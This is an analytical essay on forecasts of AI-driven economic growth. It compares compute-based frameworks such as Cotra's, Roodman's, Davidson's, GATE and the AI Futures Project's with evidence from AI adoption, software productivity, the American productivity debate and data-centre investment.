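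None of these quantities is well measured. The elasticity has the most evidence, but that evidence concerns capital and labour across whole industries, and we can infer little from it about tasks within research. For the speed of automation, Jones and Tonetti rely on a chatbot's reading of economic history, while Davidson and colleagues start from an assumed level of automation and trends in AI's progress. Neither approach measures how quickly machines are taking over research tasks now. Studies of programmers who use AI measure how much faster they finish a task, not whether the task still needs a person.

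The evidence is weakest for spillovers between research fields. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Part of the difference in output may be because the adopters were already more productive. The narrowing suggests that a large rise in research output may bring a smaller rise in useful knowledge.

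Bazzichi and colleagues also show how automation could make research less ambitious. In their model, AI makes it easier for firms to combine distant ideas, but also helps rivals replace each invention sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, inventors have too little time to profit from risky projects and turn to small improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster because small improvements come more often. In some of their simulations, however, its growth eventually slows. This would appear as a lower λ in the basic research equation, meaning that extra effort produces less new knowledge than a forecaster had assumed.

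## How frameworks from effective altruism reach their forecasts

Jones and Tonetti estimated the speed of automation from economic history, but forecasters in the effective altruism community mostly estimate it from the growth of computing. They project how much computing power developers will use to train AI and how quickly algorithms will improve. They assume that AI can do a given kind of work once the combined total passes a threshold. As the total grows, AI can do more tasks, and a growth model converts those tasks into output. In the later frameworks, some of the extra output pays for more computing, and the cycle repeats.

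Compute-based frameworks differ from estimates like Acemoglu's even before either specifies a growth equation. Estimates like his start from national accounts and wage data and treat the share of tasks exposed to AI as a fixed input. Compute-based frameworks calculate that share, which changes every year and can reach 100%.

The frameworks usually combine computing power and algorithms in one quantity, *effective compute*. This is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by how much algorithms have increased the value of each calculation. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the calculations, effective compute has doubled. Studies of past progress suggest that improvements in algorithms alone have doubled effective compute every 9 to 16 months.

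### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report that became the model for later forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. She asked how much computation it would take to train such AI with 2020 algorithms. Nobody could measure this, so she used estimates from biology, which she called "anchors". One is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another, vastly larger, is the computation evolution performed in producing the brain. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, she spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

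Cotra then projected chip prices, training budgets and algorithmic progress, and estimated the chance each year that the largest affordable training run would be big enough to produce transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

She defines transformative AI more strictly than usual, as AI that raises the growth of world output to 20–30% a year. Her dates are therefore also growth forecasts, but the growth is part of the definition rather than derived from an economic model. Someone could accept her projection of computing power and still doubt that AI trained with that much would have such an effect.

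The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits Cotra's report with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of scale, but finds its central date in the 2050s no longer plausible, since most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later frameworks still use a threshold, as Cotra did, but set it differently.

### Roodman's curve

Her colleague David Roodman reached a similar date without modelling AI. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he compiled estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (four million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion. The economy tended to grow faster as it got larger.

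A simple curve fits this history well. From the points Roodman gives for its final years, output in year *t* is roughly proportional to

(2047 − t)^(−1.8)

and the growth rate is therefore about 1.8/(2047 − t). For the year 1400 this gives 0.3%, close to historical estimates. It gives 30% in 2041 and infinite output in 2047. For 2019 it gives 6.4%, about twice the actual rate, so the world had already fallen well behind the curve when Roodman published it.

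Roodman also built a version of the model with random shocks, so that plagues and wars could delay growth and lucky inventions could speed it up. Starting from 2019, the median year in which output explodes is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and if the model is right, the chance that output never explodes is one in 10⁶⁹. Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. It missed in the same direction several times running, which a good model would not do. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and since 1990 it has been consistently low relative to them.

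The curve builds on ordinary growth theory. In Robert Solow's standard model, people invest part of output in machines and skills, while technology and the workforce grow at rates set outside the model. In Roodman's version, output is also invested in technology and the workforce. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of each input and one of output, and over a generation doubles every input, including technology. Output rises to 2 × 2, or 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 6 × 6, or 36, a ninefold increase after a fourfold one. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, output in the model exploded and then collapsed.

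Roodman took the infinity as a sign of instability, not as a literal forecast. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), he still gets a median of 2047 but presents it as an "outside view", a historical base rate to set against the common expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

### The argument for explosive growth

Open Philanthropy was using Cotra's dates to help decide what to fund, and Tom Davidson investigated whether economics gave a reason to dismiss them. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he argued that Roodman's curve had stopped applying in about 1880. Before then, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Once richer families began having fewer children, extra output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies settled at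 about 2% a year per head.

AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more AI systems. Davidson thinks the long-run models deserve little trust unless such AI arrives, so the 2047 date is not independent evidence that it will. He also adjusted the curve to start from the recent growth rate of about 3.5%, which alone delayed the predicted explosive growth by roughly 40 years.

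Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%, and in a guide to the appendices he gives his own estimate as about 30%. He got the 10% minimum by multiplying a chance of at least 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of at least one-third that explosive growth follows. His probability that growth follows draws on growth theory, but his probability that AI arrives in time comes from other sources. For human-level AI by 2080, he had Cotra's estimate of about 70%, his own earlier estimate of 15% from historical analogies, and a survey of AI practitioners whose average answer was 30% or 60% depending on the wording.

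Without such AI, he expected growth to slow. He put about 75% probability on Charles Jones's view that steady growth needs ever more research effort, which implies weaker growth over the century as population growth falls. With AI that can do research, the same equations produce explosive growth.

By contrast, in the most recent survey of long-run growth experts that Davidson could find, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth per head would average less than 5% a year to 2100. Davidson pointed out that the survey had shown them figures only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned AI. He also thought that regulation, slow physical experiments or shortages of materials might hold growth below 30%. He put the chance that some such bottleneck would do so at under one-half, but said he had spent "very little time" thinking about it. After applying Nordhaus's tests, Davidson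 lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changed it for the period after 2050.

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu revisited the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which identifies three causes that could speed up growth about tenfold. First, people can expand an AI workforce by investing, which brings back increasing returns, as in Davidson's loop. Second, that workforce could grow much faster than a human population. Third, if automation happens over a short period, so does the resulting gain in output.

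To illustrate the second cause, suppose AI workers do all the work, and each costs $30,000 in equipment and produces $60,000 of output a year. If the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, the reinvested output of each worker pays for half of another every year. If a fifth of the workers wear out each year, their number and total output both grow by 30% a year, even without new ideas. But if each worker costs $60,000, because it also needs power supplies and data centres, growth falls to 5%. An argument that full automation permits explosive growth is therefore much stronger than any argument for a particular rate.

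Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments and found none decisive. They concluded that a tenfold acceleration in economic growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. They single out four uncertainties: how strictly governments will regulate AI, whether slow-to-expand inputs such as land and energy will become bottlenecks, how much superhuman abilities are worth economically, and how fast automation can proceed. Three of these concern the economy or politics and would remain even if everyone agreed on a date for human-level AI.

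### From a threshold to a gradual takeover

Cotra's framework has a single threshold between ordinary and transformative AI. Davidson's next report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (Open Philanthropy, 2023), replaced that threshold with a gradual transition. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

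Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, that increase takes eight years. Modelling investment more carefully, to include more of the obstacles to expanding it, lengthened this to 12 years. He then let the partly capable AI help with chip design, software research and the rest of the economy, which shortened it to five years. Finally, he ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median was three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from under one year to more than 12.

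The 10,000 figure is the most important input and the least certain. Davidson thought any value from 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible, with only weak guidance from biology and existing AI systems. At threefold growth a year without help from AI, that range corresponds to between two and about 16 years.

Davidson's model also gives a median date of 2043 for AGI, compared with Cotra's 2053, although he used her distribution for the computation that AGI would need. The difference comes from larger training budgets, AI speeding up its own development, and the use of huge amounts of computing to run the finished systems.

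In Davidson's model, AI can "readily automate" a task when firms would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they treated it as a priority. The model leaves out the delay before they actually do so. A hospital that could use AI to read all its scans counts as automated even if it is still arguing with its insurers. This is close to the opposite of the OECD's method, in which the speed of adoption strongly affects the result.

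### GATE

Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model and ran its simulations, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Two years later it released its own model, presented in *GATE* (2025). The simulation has three modules, for AI development, automation and the wider economy, and users can change its inputs on a website.

**The development module** turns investment into effective compute. It starts from Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs about $30,000 and performs some 3 × 10²² calculations a year. Investors can buy more chips or pay for research into better chips and algorithms. GATE models both kinds of research with the equation for new ideas from Jones's growth theory, replacing research effort with spending and the stock of ideas with efficiency. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while better chip designs affect only chips bought later. Costs rise steeply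 if supply expands too quickly, and physical limits eventually stop efficiency from improving.

**The automation module** converts effective compute into work. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running the trained system determines the number of "digital workers". Developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting a system think for longer. In the paper's example, 100 times as much running time makes a system as capable as one trained with ten times the compute. This substitution has limits, so a hard enough task always needs a bigger training run. The idea of a compute threshold for each task comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec and from Cotra. Depending on the setting, displaced workers either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce.

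The third module is a textbook model of saving and growth. Output depends on human and digital labour, ordinary capital, and something in fixed supply, such as land. A benevolent planner divides output between consumption and various kinds of investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The planner's investment in AI feeds back into the first module.

With its default inputs, GATE predicts that world output will be growing by 30% a year by 2035. Cunningham quotes two other results from Epoch AI. Growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it is 12% when AI has automated 40%. These presumably come from different settings, since growth would otherwise fall as automation advanced. They illustrate that how fast AI automates tasks matters at least as much as how many it automates.

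Under the bottleneck formula, growth of 12% requires machines to take over 6% of the remaining tasks each year if σ is 0.5, and just over 8% if σ is 0.3. Both rates are above Jones and Tonetti's estimate of 4.2% for the computer industry. The comparison is rough, because growth in GATE also comes from adding machines to tasks that are already automated.

The planner also makes the default result hard to read as a forecast. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it will take to automate a given amount of work, so it invests enormous sums immediately. According to Cunningham, the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of world output. He also reports that investment in the supply of compute may rise about fiftyfold to more than 10% of world output, which implies that it starts at around 0.2%. Real investors don't know whether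 the work will be automated or who will collect the profits. GATE has optional settings for uncertainty about AI and for research whose benefits go to other people, and both reduce investment.

Other simplifications could push the results either way. GATE leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes its growth estimates slightly too low. Its list of tasks is fixed, so people never find new kinds of work, and it does not distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks. If robots lag far behind software, the later stages of automation would take much longer than in the model.

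When Ege Erdil said he does not personally predict growth of 30%, he meant *average* American growth over the next ten years. He could still expect growth to reach 30% by the end of that period, since a path that climbs steadily from 3% to 30% averages only about 16%. But he acknowledged that GATE does produce a 30% average with some reasonable inputs, so he appears to treat the model as one piece of evidence among several, and its default run as towards the fast end of what he expects.

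### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues predicted that superhuman AI's impact over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. They later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

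The group's forecasting model keeps effective compute but sets the threshold from the performance of current AI instead of from biology. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group originally extrapolated time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of the coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

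They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They assume that the part of the speed-up above one keeps doubling at a regular interval, so a factor of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. They have also tried using the companies' revenue.

The predicted dates moved earlier during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive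 before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. They calculated that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 (2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

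They then estimated the date in several ways. They got the second half of 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line, mid-2028 by extending the speed-up that staff report, and late 2027 by extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched the factor of 1.7, the median date was February 2027.

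The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on recent data from the same company, some of it reported by its own staff. METR's range for the overall acceleration was also wide, from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. That is the figure Lifland and colleagues used for May 2026, so AI's contribution would not have grown in six months. Lifland and colleagues were also unsure why their model had failed to anticipate the higher figure, which is a reason for caution about the February date in particular.

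Even if the dates are right, they do not determine how fast the economy will grow. In Jones and Tonetti's example of free cognitive work, the gain in GDP depended heavily on whether displaced workers found other jobs. The speed of any gain also depends on adoption, which the AI Futures Project's milestones do not measure.

### Borrowed economics and the compute assumption

Most of the economics in these frameworks comes from universities. The table separates it from what each framework adds.

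| Framework | Taken from growth theory | Main assumption of its own | Result | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | No growth model | Biology indicates how much computation transformative AI needs | Even odds by 2052 | Later frameworks keep the threshold but expect earlier dates |
| Roodman, 2020 | Solow's model, with output also paying for technology and workers | The pattern of the last 12,000 years continues | Median explosion in 2047 | Same median in 2026, as an outside view |
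| Davidson, 2021 | Jones's theory of ideas; models of automation | At least a 30% chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 | More than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100 | His 2023 model adds a path to such AI |
| Davidson, 2023 | The same, with bottlenecks between tasks | 10,000 times more effective compute takes AI from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Three years between the two; AGI in 2043 | GATE adds a fuller model of investment |
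| *GATE*, 2025 | Textbook saving and investment; Jones's equation for research | Enough effective compute automates every task | 30% growth by 2035 | Its lead author expects such growth later |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | No forecast of output | Recent acceleration at a leading company continues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Replaces their August forecast |

Most objections an economist could raise to the growth equations in Davidson's models or GATE would therefore also apply to work by Solow or Jones. These models differ from that work most clearly in assuming that some finite amount of computing, with algorithms that improve along a single scale, yields AI able to replace workers in nearly all tasks.

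There is good evidence for part of this. Researchers have found that AI systems' performance improves predictably as developers train them with more compute, and Cotra's bet on scale has held up since 2020. But those findings measure how well a system predicts text or scores on a benchmark. To estimate what share of the economy's tasks AI could do, a forecaster also has to assume how much compute each task needs, including tasks that no existing system can do. Nobody has measured that relationship, and Davidson's range of 10 to 100 million for one part of it is a fair indication of how little anyone knows. Treating algorithms as a multiplier on compute also assumes that no task needs a discovery that more compute couldn't replace.

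Some economists now make a version of this assumption too. Restrepo supposes that AGI could do all valuable work given enough compute, and Korinek and Suh's model ranks tasks by the computation they require. In Cunningham's summary of their paper, growth rises to about 18% a year if there is a most difficult task and AI can do it within 20 years. In their business-as-usual scenario there is no most difficult task, so automation is never complete. Korinek and Suh present these as alternative scenarios, while Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project assign probabilities and dates to the first kind of scenario. They have to base those on evidence about AI, because growth theory doesn't provide them.

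## Evidence from adoption, productivity and investment

Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do can still differ by decades about when output will change. Davidson's 2023 model and GATE leave out the delay between AI gaining a capability and people using it, while Arnon and the OECD include a period of slow adoption.

### Why earlier technologies took decades

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of production. This required new buildings, new ways of supervising work and different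 hiring and training, most of which factories had to work out by trial and error.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan take this history from the economist Paul David and expect AI to follow a similar path. Computers also followed a similar path. American offices filled up with personal computers between 1987 and 1995, but output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a CSIS analysis by the economist Philip Luck. The boom came between 1995 and 2000, when output grew by about 5% a year.

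These cases are evidence of a long delay for technologies that force firms to reorganise. But early computers were also expensive and limited, so part of the delay came from waiting for better machines. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore need to show that better AI will not remove the delay, and they argue this by separating four stages. Narayanan gives an example of each in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Individuals start using the product to make simple apps. Finally, organisations and whole industries adapt to it. A better model directly improves only the first stage.

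The later stages are slow partly because people doing high-stakes work need to know how a system will fail before they rely on it. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier catalogued about 50 uses of predictive software in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

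Institutions can slow the adoption of even well-understood technology. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the harm from the delay is widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, rather than the bottlenecks. In law, they add, AI may help both sides of a dispute produce more documents without improving the outcome.

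A September 2025 follow-up in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to its view, nor a breakthrough less. This follows from its argument, but it means that the advances in AI since then hardly test that argument, and only evidence about use and output can.

### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, a sufficiently capable AI system could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and plan the reorganisation. If it could do a whole job and not just some of the tasks, a firm could take it on much as it takes on a remote worker. Entrepreneurs could also build new firms around AI without waiting for old ones to change. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, in response to Kapoor and Narayanan's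 logic, that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not show they will keep resembling those of past technologies.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they still expect the main limits to lie outside the technology. An AI system might write an application to a medical regulator in an hour, but if the regulator requires two years of follow-up data on patients, the trial will still take two years. How much AI can speed up its own adoption therefore depends on how much of the delay is work rather than waiting.

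The evidence on how quickly people adopt AI is mixed. Companies can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, which removes one old source of delay. But almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use then rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. The increase came more from a change to the product than from an advance in capability, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, but it happened very quickly.

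OpenAI has also sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on AI advice about pesticides, which suggests that, at least in 2025, deploying AI still required human engineers. However, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson reports that a small group of "power users" automate entire processes with AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. These cases show that some organisations can change quickly, but not how soon the rest will follow. None of this evidence compares how long similar firms take to reorganise around more and less capable AI, which would be a proper test.

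### Current use of AI

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily.

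These figures are compatible because they count different things. Most businesses are small, so a survey that counts every firm once gives small firms far more weight than a survey of workers does. If nine firms have ten employees each, a tenth has 410, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use it but 82% of workers have an employer that does. Employees may also use a chatbot without their employer knowing. The surveys also cover different periods. The Census Bureau asks businesses about the previous two weeks, while Gallup's 53% includes people who used a chatbot a few times in a year.

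AI's effect on output depends more on hours of use than on the number of users. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Their estimate equals the share of working hours multiplied by a time saving of 25%, which is essentially Acemoglu's calculation with hours of use in place of exposed tasks.

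The same survey found that people had adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers, which had reached 20% of adults after three years. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that computers were expensive, while chatbots can be free. They think AI could even be spreading more slowly if adoption is measured in hours of use, because computer owners may have used their machines more.

The 2026 surveys support the assumption that regular use takes years to spread, even when the technology is cheap and easily available. They don't settle what happens when AI can do a whole job, because they count a firm where one employee uses AI the same as a firm that has automated its accounts department. If a few firms automated whole departments, they could raise output a lot while barely changing the share of firms that use AI.

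### More code, but not much more software

Programmers adopted AI early, and it should spread easily in software development because code is text, computers can test much of it automatically, and regulators impose few barriers. If AI produces large firm-level gains anywhere, it should produce them there.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes do not seem to have been noticeably worse. The study shows that a firm can change its working habits quickly when managers insist. But developers can also increase the number of changes by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and the study does not establish that customers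 got twice as much useful software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, combine it with the rest of the program and persuade others to use the software.

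This looks like the bottleneck that many growth models assume, but its severity is unclear. Suppose coding activity rises by the full 180%, to 2.8 times its old level, while all the other work behind a release stays the same. A 30% rise in releases would then be consistent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 if coding originally made up about 36% of the work, or with an elasticity of one if it made up about 25%. Without knowing coding's share, we cannot infer the elasticity, which determines whether still better coding tools would add much more.

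Even if 30% more releases meant 30% more software of the same value, American GDP would rise by only about 0.6%, because software makes up about 2% of it. The flat downloads suggest that the true gain is lower. But people in these studies used AI mainly to write code. AI that could also review code and plan products would relieve some of the bottlenecks that held back releases.

### The dispute over American productivity

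In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that American labour productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Ma (2026) explains the basis for this estimate in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace, which implied higher output per worker.

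Brynjolfsson interprets the increase as the upturn of a "J-curve". When firms take up a new technology, they first spend time and money on reorganising, which adds to costs but not to measured output. Productivity dips or stagnates, then rises as the reorganisation begins to increase output. He added that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

Others doubted that there was an unusual rise in productivity to explain. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, put 2025 productivity growth, based on total hours worked, at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. It added that output had grown at least two percentage points faster than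 employment in nearly a third of years since 1950.

Luck, writing for CSIS, dates the faster growth to 2022 and offers another explanation for it. Firms had kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. Suppose a company needs 95 people but employs 100. If five leave and it does not replace them, its output per worker rises by about 5% without any new technology.

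As evidence, he notes that hours worked grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output grew about as fast as before. In the computer boom of the 1990s, output growth rose. He also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of TFP, which removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It rose by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5%.

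Falling hours alone would not rule out AI, since automation is meant to save labour. Luck's comparison of industries is therefore more informative. He tried six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted where hours growth slowed or productivity accelerated. Hours growth slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021.

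The industry figures are good evidence that AI did not cause the first part of the acceleration, but they stop in 2024, before the year Brynjolfsson relies on and before the more capable agents of late 2025. The evidence for 2025 is tentative and mixed. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics pointed out that the information and communication technology industry increased its output in the third quarter while its employment fell, and argued that it had already corrected its earlier overhiring. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculated that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP. By July 2026 he thought that labour productivity growth had slowed and that TFP was falling, whereas Brynjolfsson was waiting for a sustained period of strong growth.

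Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, takes a position between the two. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (9 November 2026), he wrote that he believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but that the signs are "debatable and not large". He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and readier to spend, raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

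The November simulation seems to conflict with his earlier estimate, quoted in The Nightly, that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, but the two measure different things. The earlier figure compares one kind of spending with total growth, while the simulation estimates how large the economy would have been without the boom, with less spending on imports and lower interest rates. The simulation measures the effect of building data centres and deliberately leaves out any productivity gains from the AI that runs in them, so it is not evidence that AI is of little use to firms.

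Furman's forecast appears in 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. He expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. He thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. In his view, most firms hardly use AI, some are losing productivity while they work out how to use it, and perhaps a tenth have succeeded. He is optimistic because the other firms could catch up even if the models stopped improving.

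National statistics cannot yet settle most of the disagreements between the models. The two estimates for 2025 differ by 0.8 percentage points, more than ten times the yearly effect that Acemoglu predicts, so the effect would be undetectable in these figures even if his forecast were right. The data count against any model in which AI should already have raised growth by several percentage points. But in models with strong bottlenecks, growth accelerates only after machines have taken over most tasks, so those models also predict little change in growth in 2026.

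### Growth implied by investment

Productivity statistics describe the past, but investment reflects what companies expect, and they evidently expect a lot from AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of spending on American data centres and their power supply from 2025 to 2032. At about 3.6% of GDP a year, this would be larger than the country's canal, railway, electrification, motorway or telecommunications booms.

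Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work out how productive AI would have to be to justify such spending. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in the AI sector is

Y = z^(1−α)·K^α

where z is productivity, K is capital and α is the sector's capital share, which they set at a third. Firms keep investing until another dollar of capital earns just enough to cover the return that investors require, r, and the capital that wears out, δ:

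α·Y/K = r + δ

The amount of capital that satisfies this condition is proportional to productivity. Economists can therefore use the amount of capital firms are adding to infer how much more productive firms think capital has become.

Wachter and Wachter use spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which came to $155 billion in 2022. They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and that the 2022 spending only replaced what had worn out, so the original stock was $620 billion. They expect the companies to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, including $1,090 billion in 2027, which is their own estimate because no company has published a forecast for that year. After allowing for replacement, this spending would raise the stock to about $1,670 billion, or 2.7 times the original. They infer that productivity in the AI sector has risen by the same factor.

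The calculation assumes that the whole expansion happens in the first year and that three more years of wear must then be offset. In fact, the companies spend most of the money late in the period. Adding up the same figures year by year gives a stock 3.5 times the original by the end of 2027, rather than 2.7, so this assumption lowers the estimate. Other simplifications raise it. For example, Wachter and Wachter treat dollar amounts as quantities, but Carollo and colleagues find that prices have climbed for memory chips and other parts that data centres need, so some of the extra spending buys the same equipment at a higher price.

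Wachter and Wachter infer the effect on GDP from the return that investors require, which they assume is 15% a year. Because 25% of the capital wears out each year, each dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year to cover both. Capital gets a third of the sector's output, so each dollar of capital implies $1.20 of annual output. An extra $1,050 billion of capital therefore implies about $1,260 billion of extra output, or roughly 5% of the economy in their model.

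The forecast is thus little more than the amount invested multiplied by the return needed to justify the investment. It is also sensitive to the share of output that goes to owners of capital, which might be two-thirds instead of a third in a sector that relies mostly on chips. The same investment would then raise GDP by about 2.6%.

Larger gains require further jumps in productivity. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030, which gives the following scenarios.

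| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the 5% comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it expresses maximum uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, so the two larger figures depend on that prior. Even their "singularity" scenario adds only about 7% a year on average over seven years, well short of explosive growth. It also falls short of what some industry leaders describe. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would need about three further jumps.

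All of this assumes that the companies are investing rationally. Wachter and Wachter say their method reveals the productivity gain that managers *believe* has happened. If managers are investing in a bubble, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, the gain may not exist. Companies may also overinvest in a race that each expects to win. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the sole survivor, and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The results show that every company is betting on a large gain, but not whether any of those bets is sound.

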